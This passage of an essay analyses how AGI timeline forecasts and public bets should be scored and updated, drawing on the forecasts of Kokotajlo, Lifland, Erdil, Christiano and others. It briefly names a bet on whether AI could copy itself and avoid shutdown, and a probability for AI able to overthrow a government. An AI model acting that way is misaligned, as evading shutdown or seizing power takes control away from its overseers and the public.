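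A forecaster who keeps pushing back the date still loses points for the years that pass without AGI. Anna gave only a 50% chance that the first five years would pass without it, and a 1 in 16 chance that twenty would. If she had been saying "five years" for twenty years, her log score would be 4 bits worse than that of someone who had been sure AGI would not come in that time.

Real forecasts also move later for other reasons. The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's medians, reconstructed mostly from public statements. Where he named only a year, the last column counts to the middle of that year.

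| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3.4 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 |

Kokotajlo's forecast date for AGI stayed the same for two years, so the wait got shorter, as one would expect if he thought AGI was likely to come at a particular stage of development. Then in 2025 the date moved back by about three and a half years. With a constant yearly chance of AGI, an uneventful year would move the date back by only one year. Kokotajlo attributed the first move mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmark scores and real ability, and said that a slowdown in pretraining had probably shaped his intuitions.

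Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved earlier, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. The years without AGI would have pushed it later on their own, so other evidence must have outweighed their effect.

### Seventy years of failed attempts

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since the 1950s, and some people take their long failure as a reason to expect many more years of it. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out how strong that reason is. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and heard only once a year how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI had arrived. In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failed years, the chance for the next one is

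1 ÷ (N + n/v),

where 1/N is the chance that the person gave to the first year, and v sets how slowly failures lower it.

With Davidson's central values, N = 300 and v = 1, the 64 failed years up to 2020 lowered the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Six more failures would lower it to 1 in 370. Each failed year changes the estimate little because failure was already the expected outcome.

The first-year chance matters far more. Laplace's rule of succession is an 18th-century method for estimating the chance that the next trial will succeed from past successes and failures. It gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and, after 64 years without AGI, still gives a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that someone in 1956 should have been 91% sure of AGI within ten years, which Davidson considered far too optimistic. His own estimate for 2036 was about 8%, and he found anything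 from 1% to 18% plausible. He concluded that the failure so far was not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Someone could go below about 5% only if they had expected, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson also tried other definitions of a trial. When he counted growth in computing power instead of calendar years, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15%, because companies were about to expand computing power quickly, which counted as many trials in a short time. By the same reasoning, if AGI depends mostly on computing power, a year without AGI is much stronger evidence against short timelines when companies are multiplying their computing power than it was in the 1970s.

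His method deliberately ignores how close AI is to AGI. He acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought ignoring it made his figures for the next few years too high, since the best AI was still far from AGI. That is harder to argue in late 2026, when AI may be speeding up progress at a leading company by a factor of 1.7.

### Revisions that forecasters can see coming

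Anna gives a 50% chance to AGI within five years. After one uneventful year she will give only 43% to the same deadline, and she is already 87% sure that this will happen. It may seem that she should lower her estimate now. She shouldn't, because there is also a 13% chance that AGI arrives and her estimate rises to 100%:

0.129 × 100% + 0.871 × 42.6% ≈ 50%.

Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that a rational forecaster can often predict the direction of her next revision, but the average of the possible revisions, weighted by her probability for each, must be zero.

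A forecaster can reasonably make several revisions in the same direction, which weakens the challenge Barnett put to Erdil in 2025, when he asked why Erdil didn't "update all the way" after repeatedly shortening his timeline. Carlsmith gives the example of someone in a boat who is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. She expects to see a sign after one mile only if there is no waterfall. If there is a waterfall, she has a 10% chance of dying, so her risk is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that she will see no sign and her estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that she will see the sign and it will fall to zero. A forecaster who thinks AI might stall is in a similar position. Each year without a stall should make their forecast date for AGI somewhat earlier, and a real stall would make it much later.

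There is a limit to how much forecasters can expect to change their minds. Carlsmith notes that they should give at most a 1 in x chance that their probability for something will ever become x times higher. In 2023 Erdil gave AGI by 2027 a 6% chance, and said he would raise this to 30% if AI reached the fourth stage of Kokotajlo's scenario. That is a fivefold increase, so to be consistent he had to think there was at most a 1 in 5 chance he would ever become that confident.

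The essay also criticises people who count events as evidence for their view but refuse to count the absence of such events as evidence against it. It is about the risk of catastrophe, but forecasters can easily make the same mistake about when AGI will arrive. Anyone who shortens their timeline when a new model impresses them should lengthen it when one disappoints them.

### Forecasts that depend on 2027

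Anna's constant yearly chance spreads her probability so widely that one year without AGI doesn't change her forecast much. Suppose that at the start of 2027 she instead gives AGI a 55% chance of arriving that year, 20% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 15% later. If 2027 passes without AGI, she divides the other figures by 0.45. They become 44%, 22% and 33%, and her median moves from 2027 to 2029.

If Ben had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2027, a 2027 without it would provide log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.45), or 1.1 bits, of evidence for his view. That is as much as six and a half years without AGI provided when Anna's chance was the same every year. Someone who puts more than half of their probability on one year therefore can't say afterwards that a single year without AGI is no evidence.

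Some forecasters are now in this position. In their November revision, Lifland and colleagues all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, and they gave expert-level AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Against a sceptic who gives expert-level AI 5%, they would lose the following amounts if it doesn't arrive:

| Probability of arrival before 2028 | Bits for the sceptic if it doesn't arrive | Onlooker's probability that the sceptic is right, starting from 50% |
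|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 66% |
| 65% | 1.4 | 73% |

A forecaster at 35% would lose as much as Anna's constant-chance forecast loses in about three years. A forecaster at 65% would lose as much as hers loses in almost nine years, though both forecasters could still be right about 2028.

These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a long pause in 2027 would leave them untested. The group was inconsistent about this until August 2026. According to Lifland and colleagues, their supplementary material implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, but some of them had assumed there would be none. The assumption makes sense for forecasting what technology makes possible, but it also gives the forecasters an excuse for being wrong unless they say beforehand how long a pause would have to be to count.

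A failed forecast can also become vaguer. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its range of dates for the Automated Coder. It replied that the range should narrow on average, but could widen if the date seemed to be getting later. The remaining probability would then spread over more years, partly because the supply of computing power and researchers is likely to grow more slowly in the future. So a forecaster who now gives 2027 more than 50% might never again put that much probability on a single year, and later uneventful years would be weaker evidence against her forecast.

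### Evidence from what did happen

A year without AGI still brings a great deal of other news, which can point in the opposite direction. Kokotajlo has described a way to use it:

1. Write a detailed scenario of how AI will develop.
2. Wait, then check whether events are following roughly the same path.
3. If they are, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
4. Move the remaining dates to match.

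This is how he and Lifland arrived at their figure of about 65% for the pace of *AI 2027* in February 2026. The AI Futures Project reported very uneven results:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
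| Length of coding tasks that AI can usually complete | A rising curve | 104% of the pace of a corrected curve, 66% of the published one, which contained an error |

The scenario has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. That stage begins about 21 months after publication in April 2025 and ends after about 33. At 65% of the pace it would begin after

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months,

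or in December 2027, and end in mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and after allowing for this it got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

By July the estimated pace had risen to about 75%, which on the simple calculation brings the start forward to August 2027. In August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they used and how they combined them. They had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the earlier and later figures are not strictly comparable. The forecasters also saw no sign of the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects, which happens in the scenario in mid-2026.

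It is harder to say which side these results favour, because long-timeline forecasters have not said what pace they expected. Suppose that Anna expected 80%, and that both she and Ben allowed for a typical error of about 30%:

| Pace Ben expected | If the actual pace is 65% | If it is 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 bits for Anna | 3.1 bits for Anna |
| 60% | 0.3 bits for Ben | 0.4 bits for Anna |

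A year without AGI gives Ben a sixth of a bit of evidence over Anna. If he expected progress on benchmarks and revenue to be half as fast as she did, a year of results could provide ten times as much evidence for one of them. But if he also expected rapid progress on these measures, as many sceptics do, the results would hardly help to show whose forecast was better.

An article on the blog Second Thoughts raised the related objection that the 65% average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The average concealed a much larger shortfall in the measure most important to the dispute, AI's contribution to the speed of software research, which was at only 17% of the predicted level. The AI Futures Project explained that it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was about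 what it had originally assumed for early 2025.

Detailed evidence can also move dates quickly. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder both moved about a year and a half earlier. Three uneventful months would have pushed a constant-chance forecast back by three months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for going the other way:

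- METR had improved its measurements, and new models from three companies continued the fast trend.
- Kokotajlo now thought that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland every 4.5 months. Both had previously said 5.5.
- Kokotajlo was so impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 that he reduced the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.
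- Anthropic's coding agent was earning over $2.5 billion a year only nine months after its release.

The third reason is that Kokotajlo changed his judgement about the finishing line. Moving it from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or over six months at 4 months per doubling. So on a simple extrapolation, about a third of his shift came from his impression of one model. Another forecaster could have accepted all the measurements and shifted their forecast much less.

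Steady progress can also lengthen a forecaster's timeline if they had thought a faster year was plausible. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* lowered its estimated chance of full automation of AI research before 2028, even though AI was still improving quickly. The author had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress, and it hadn't. The steady trend was a reasonable argument for raising the chance of automation by 2033, but the author did not think it outweighed the evidence against it. Someone who had never expected a breakthrough year would not have had this reason to update.

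### Whether short-timeline forecasters are ever wrong

Critics complain that short-timeline forecasters are never proved wrong, because they name a new date whenever an old one passes. Scott Alexander responds to this kind of complaint in the Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe, then says the same about 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient takes each dose without harm, concludes that the doctor is a fraud, and dies after 1,000 mg. The doctor was right to warn each time, since some dose had to be dangerous and nobody knew which.

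Alexander's calculation assumes that each warning gave disaster a low probability. If one theory gives a 2% chance of disaster at every step and another gives none, three safe steps lower the first theory's probability from 50% to 48.5%. But he accepts that someone who keeps giving a 98% chance to things that don't happen should quickly lose people's trust.

The complaint is therefore fair to someone who said AGI would almost certainly come this year, but not to someone who gave it a 10% chance. Many public predictions don't include a probability, so it is hard to tell how far the complaint applies to them. Anthropic, for example, said it expected powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for naming a date, but had to make the prediction more precise before anyone could test it. It calls the prediction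 unlikely to come true, and says it would have been better if Anthropic had also predicted what would happen along the way.

*AI 2027* is also partly responsible for the confusion about its forecast. By the time it came out, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the earlier year because he still thought it the most likely one, and because "it would be annoying to change". A reader who remembers only the title will think the forecast has failed if 2027 is uneventful. The team's medians at the time were later, so an uneventful 2027 would count against their forecasts much less than that reader supposes. It would count more against the higher probabilities that some of them gave in November 2026.

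A forecaster can miss a date and still be closer than the critics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much too little progress, and AI experts had also expected too little. Mostly, only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when they said something was six months away, it was reasonable to expect it in 6 to 18 months. Their dates often passed without the event, but people who expected it years later could be further off.

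The critics' strongest point is that forecasters should say in advance what would count as failure. In 2026 Alexander gave a 25% chance to AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. Readers of Astral Codex Ten proposed bets on whether employment in those jobs would fall. One offered odds of 3 to 1, at which someone with a 25% chance of winning only breaks even. Others pointed out that Alexander had forecast what AI could do, and that he gave only a 25% chance to AI actually doing half of those jobs within three years of becoming able to. Employment could therefore stay steady through 2027 even if his forecast was right. The readers couldn't agree on a test of ability either. One thought Anthropic's Fable model already met Alexander's definition, and another said it obviously didn't, because it still got stuck in loops and wrote nonsense.

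## What the cases share and where they differ

Forecasters have also bet on what AI will do to the world. In January 2017 Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world before 2030, and Caplan (2017) published the terms. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on an economic boom, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms.

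The table lists both bets alongside the earlier cases. Each pair begins with the side that thinks the event more likely, and a cell is empty where nobody stated a probability.

| First side / second side | Event | First side's probability | Second side's probability | Bits for the first side if yes | Bits for the second side if no | Answer due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky / Christiano | AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2025 | Yes |
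| AI experts / superforecasters | AI wins Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2025 | Yes |
| Tomás B. / Barnett and Besiroglu | At least two of seven milestones by 2026 | | | | | January 2026 | Conceded in 2023 |
| Kokotajlo / Erdil, in 2023 | AGI by 2027 | 50% | 6% | 3.1 | 0.9 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Brundage / Marcus | AI can do eight of ten tasks | 91%, from the odds | | | | End of 2027 | Open |
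| Kokotajlo / Erdil, in 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | Over 50% | 20% | At least 1.3 | At least 0.7 | Start of 2029 | Open |
| *AI 2027*'s authors / Narayanan and Kapoor | Strong AGI before 2029 | | | | | Start of 2029 | Open |
| Yudkowsky / Caplan | AI ends the world before 2030 | | | | | January 2030 | Open |
| Concerned group / sceptics | METR finds that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 4.6 | 0.4 | End of 2030 | Open |
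| MacAskill and others / Moll and Ho | US output per person grows 15% in a year | | | | | Early 2034 | Open |

In all five rows where both sides gave a probability, a yes would be stronger evidence than a no, but at least one side, and usually both, thought a no more likely. Only METR's finding could by itself move an onlooker from even odds to more than 10 to 1, and the sceptics gave it a 1% chance. In the other five rows, at least one side gave no probability, so people will have to guess how much weight to give the outcome.

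### Extending the same trend

Suppose Anna expects AI revenue to keep doubling every year, while Ben expects it to level off at 1,000 times its starting level. On the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve,

Ben's growth rate = Anna's growth rate × (1 − level ÷ 1,000).

At level 10, Ben's curve grows only 1% more slowly than Anna's. The last column of the table assumes a typical measurement error of about 30%.

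| Years from the start | Level on Ben's curve | How much slower it is growing | Level on Anna's curve | Expected evidence from one measurement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 10 | 1% | 10.1 | 0.001 |
| 6.8 | 100 | 10% | 111 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 500 | 50% | 999 | 3.8 |

After nearly seven years of observation, Anna and Ben still have almost nothing to bet on, even though they disagree about whether there is any limit. About three years later, a single measurement would probably show which of them is right.

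In several of the cases, forecasters who disagreed about the longer-term course of AI made similar near-term predictions. Christiano and Yudkowsky both extrapolated existing trends for as long as they could, and Kokotajlo's median forecast for energy use in 2027 matched his critic's. Todd found that most forecasters, whatever they thought about AGI, correctly expected little effect on output or employment by late 2026.

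Forecasters who extend the same trend can also be wrong together. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. A result that surprises nearly everyone does little to show whose forecast of AGI is better.

However, this explanation works only when there is one obvious trend to extend. In early 2025 there were two, because progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd says his forecasts often fell halfway between them. Two forecasters who had committed to different trends could have made a good bet and settled it within a year or so.

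### Waiting for a threshold

With the two growth curves, Anna's and Ben's forecasts differ slightly from the start, so more precise measurements would help separate them. A threshold is a worse problem, because the forecasts may not differ until it is reached. If Anna expects progress to accelerate only after AI can do a company's research unaided, and Ben doesn't expect it to accelerate at all, they may forecast the same numbers until then, in which case measuring the trend more precisely would not help.

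This fits the 2026 debate, in which Erdil mainly doubted Kokotajlo's claim that progress would speed up a lot once companies had automated AI research. It also fits the joint statement in which the *AI 2027* team and its critics agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI was close. It doesn't fit Marcus and Brundage, who disagreed about what AI could do within three years.

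MacAskill's side wins the growth bet if US output per person in any quarter is at least 15% above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. Using the peak keeps a rebound from a deep recession from counting, and the two sides also agreed to count only humans in the population. They could agree about growth from 2027 to 2029 and still disagree about 2033. MacAskill's side could win early, but Moll and Ho can't win before early 2034.

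### Wide distributions

In the 2025 conversation, Erdil agreed that his timelines were about three times as long as Barnett's. Barnett thought the gap between himself and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was perhaps about as large, according to Epoch AI's transcript. Whether AGI's arrival would settle a threefold disagreement depends on how uncertain each forecaster is.

Suppose Anna's median is 10 years and Ben's is 30. Both have lognormal distributions and give an 80% chance to the range from a sixth of their median to six times it, which is about as wide as Toby Ord's range. The standard deviation σ of the logarithm is then 1.4. If Anna and Ben could learn the exact date of AGI, the expected evidence would be

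(ln 3)² ÷ (2σ² × ln 2) ≈ 0.44 bits.

So even after learning the final answer, an onlooker would usually be unsure whose forecast was better. If each range ran only from half to twice its median, the figure would be about 3 bits.

Wide distributions help explain why AGI's arrival date might do so little to settle the disagreement between forecasters, but forecasters with narrow distributions can also agree about the near term. Someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2035 and someone certain that it will arrive in 2045 have distributions that don't overlap, yet they can make all the same predictions for 2027.

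### Stories with movable parts

Many forecasters start from a picture of how AI will develop rather than a set of numbers. In 2021, for example, Yudkowsky had a detailed account of how the world might end but declined to name figures for benchmarks or wages. Forecasters can keep such a picture through many surprises, because they can change one part and leave the rest as it was.

Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A theory yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic alone isn't enough to tell which. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they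 proposed another unknown planet, but it didn't exist, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

*Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, an essay sympathetic to long timelines, noted that AI scored very well on FrontierMath but had not produced any peer-reviewed theorem from start to finish. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. A long-timeline forecaster could respond by abandoning the long timeline or by abandoning the assumption that original mathematics requires much of what AGI requires.

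Probabilities can show how to divide the blame. Suppose Ben was 80% sure that AGI was decades away and, independently, 60% sure of that assumption about mathematics. If both were true, he gave major AI results by 2026 a 5% chance, and otherwise he gave them 50%. After the results arrive:

| Ben's belief | Before | After | After, if he had been certain of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is decades away | 80% | 65% | 29% |
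| Original mathematics requires much of what AGI requires | 60% | 30% | 100% |

Ben is right to mainly blame the assumption, since he was less sure of it. But the results should still reduce his confidence in a long timeline by about 1.1 bits. He also needs to have stated his 60% before seeing the results. If he mentions his doubts about mathematics only afterward, nobody can tell whether he is reasoning well or making excuses.

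Todd has at least identified the assumption that failed. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median respondent also did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, like the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054.

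Short-timeline forecasters can also revise some of their assumptions without changing their timelines. Cotra saw that the absence of good personal assistants hardly counted against Kokotajlo's view, because he had never thought they had to arrive long before superintelligence. This flexibility explains why Barnett could lose his bet and keep a median of 2047, and why one surprising result so rarely changes anyone's mind about AGI.

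### Money after a transformation

A bettor who wins because AI has transformed the world may not have much use for the money, which changes what the odds reveal. In the growth bet, MacAskill's side risks $1 to win $4. They break even at a 20% chance of the boom if a dollar will be worth the same to them either way. If the boom would make them so much richer that a dollar mattered half as much, the break-even probability p would satisfy

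p × 4 × 0.5 = 1 − p,

which gives 33%. The agreement adjusts the payments for consumer prices, but that doesn't solve this problem. It partly avoids it for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

Alex Tabarrok, who called bets a tax on bullshit, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he didn't think either side was bullshitting and that he would side with Moll. Even if both sides are sincere, the odds show only that their estimates probably fall on opposite sides of some break-even point. Those estimates could be 40% and 2%, or 21% and 19%.

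Someone who bets that the world will end may not be alive to collect, so the optimist usually pays in advance, and the pessimist can use the money in the meantime. In 2017, Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 in a bet on whether AI would wipe out humans on the Earth's surface before 2030. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still there at the start of that year.

Payment in advance makes the bet possible, but it also turns it into something very like a loan. Let q be Caplan's probability that the world survives, and r the real interest rate he could earn elsewhere over the 13 years:

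expected repayment from Yudkowsky = q × $200

expected repayment from an ordinary loan = q × $100 × (1 + r)¹³

Caplan's q appears on both sides and cancels, so his view of the danger doesn't affect which option he should prefer. The two options are equally good when r is about 5.5%, and Caplan described the bet as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that rate. The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky if he could borrow elsewhere. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and suggested that its value was in getting two prominent intellectuals on record.

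Yudkowsky commented, though, that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, so he had jokingly looked for a way to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a later bet in which he paid Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030. Repaying double in under four years amounts to a real interest rate of at least 19% a year, so Colburn could probably have borrowed more cheaply elsewhere. He may have been willing to pay extra to make his view public.

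Caplan argues that people who really expected AI to kill everyone would be borrowing heavily, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who gives catastrophe a 30% chance still expects a 70% chance of having to repay the debt, and may have little use for extra spending money in the meantime.

Concerns about payment clearly put some people off the bet that Barnett and Besiroglu offered in 2022. But those concerns don't explain why forecasters can't find something to disagree about. Kokotajlo and Erdil risked no money on their podcast and still found only a small gap.

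### Why some pairs did better

Marcus and Brundage could agree on a bet because Brundage was confident enough to offer odds of 10 to 1 on views he had already stated publicly. Almost anyone less confident could have taken the other side. They also chose abilities that AI might have by a fixed date, so they did not have to wait for AGI to transform the economy. In the Olympiad bet, by contrast, Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal unlikely, so their forecasts differed little.

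By late 2026 more people were making forecasts that events could soon contradict. In 2022 Christiano gave a 25% chance to transformative AI by 2040. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he now gives a one in three chance to superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows AI down. Erdil gave 10% to 20% to an intelligence explosion over three years, so suppose that he would give Christiano's event 5% in the first of them. By November 2027 the answer would provide

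- log₂(0.333 ÷ 0.05), or 2.7 bits, for Christiano's forecast if it happens;
- log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.667), or 0.5 bits, for Erdil's if it doesn't.

The expected evidence is 0.3 to 0.6 bits, depending on whose probability is right, compared with 0.05 bits for the Olympiad bet. Christiano has become easier to test mainly because he now gives a large probability to something that could happen within a year. He and Erdil would still have to agree on what counts as a slowdown. Otherwise, they could disagree about whether a "no" meant his forecast had failed.

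### Whether overlapping views are empty

A view can have content even if the person who holds it can't name an observation that would separate it from the alternative. In the growth-curve example, Anna's and Ben's forecasts stay within 11% of each other for almost seven years, but only one includes a ceiling. In 2023, Kokotajlo and Erdil were nearly 150 years apart on the date of an energy boom. A government would plan very differently depending on which of them it believed, even though they might expect the same things over the next year.

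The charge is more convincing against people who claim that events have proved them right, as Christiano objected in 2021. Overlap between the two sides' predictions should also worry anyone who is very confident. Going from even odds to 95% takes log₂ 19, or 4.2, bits of evidence. If the next few years can provide only half a bit each, the last few probably didn't provide much more. Most of that confidence must then come from arguments about evolution, economic history or the returns to research. Those arguments may be good, but other informed people have heard them and have not been persuaded.

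The opposite conclusion is that the overlap simply reflects honest uncertainty. I. J. Good's measure supports this for people who have published their probabilities, because a wide range scores worse than a narrow one when AGI arrives near the median. Anna's range runs from a sixth of her median to six times it. If AGI arrived exactly at her median, she would score 1.4 bits worse than if her range had run from half to twice the median. She accepted that lower score in order to lose less if her median was far off. Cotra did something similar in 2023, when she gave real probability to both Kokotajlo's fast scenario and Erdil's slow one.

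But overlap can also come from vagueness, as with the word "probably" in the joint statement. So honest uncertainty is the better explanation for Kokotajlo, Erdil, Cotra and Ord, who gave numbers. It is fair to keep asking forecasters who haven't given numbers to do so before crediting them with caution.

### Adding up small questions

If no single question can separate two forecasts, perhaps a hundred weak ones could. That depends on how strongly the answers are correlated. If every pair of answers has correlation c, and each answer is treated as a noisy measurement of the same underlying difference, then n questions are worth about as much as

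n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones.

| Questions asked | Worth if uncorrelated | Worth if c = 0.1 | Worth if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

If answers to the questions have even a weak correlation of 0.1, any number of questions can provide no more evidence than ten independent ones. If Anna gives 60% and Ben 50% on each, the limit is about 0.3 bits in total, but reaching odds of 10 to 1 takes 3.3 bits. Questions that provide 0.3 bits each, like the one about an explosion before 2029, could provide up to 3 bits together, so a few good questions are much more useful than hundreds of weak ones.

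Todd's review suggests that questions about AI progress are often correlated. AI scored higher than most people expected on FrontierMath and on a programming benchmark. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion in combined annualised revenue, more than the $90 billion superforecasters had expected by December. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability reached three hours in April, a level most forecasters expected only by the end of the year. Someone who knew the first two results could have guessed the direction of the others. But most forecasters were roughly right about output and employment, so a question about the economy would probably have added more information than another benchmark.

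*Five Hinge‑Questions* tries to spread its questions out in this way. It proposes bets on the following:

- whether Nvidia's data-centre revenue and the big companies' AI spending double in a year;
- whether equally large training runs take a quarter of the time 18 months later, without much better chips;
- whether each of Nvidia's H100 chips earns over $100,000 a year by the end of 2027, up from about $10,000;
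- whether a major economy grows by 6% per person for three years running before general-purpose robots are common;
- whether a leading AI company delays a model by at least six months for safety reasons.

The essay says the answers are not independent. If spending keeps growing fast and algorithms keep improving fast, for example, AI is more likely to speed up its own development. The rule for combining the answers can also give contradictory results. Three optimistic answers are supposed to put the median for AGI between 2026 and 2029, and two pessimistic ones after 2040, so anyone who gives three optimistic answers and two pessimistic ones meets both conditions.

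Individual questions need checking too. The essay treats much faster training as strong evidence that software alone can accelerate AI, but a reader pointed out that a company could speed up training just as much by buying a larger cluster of chips.
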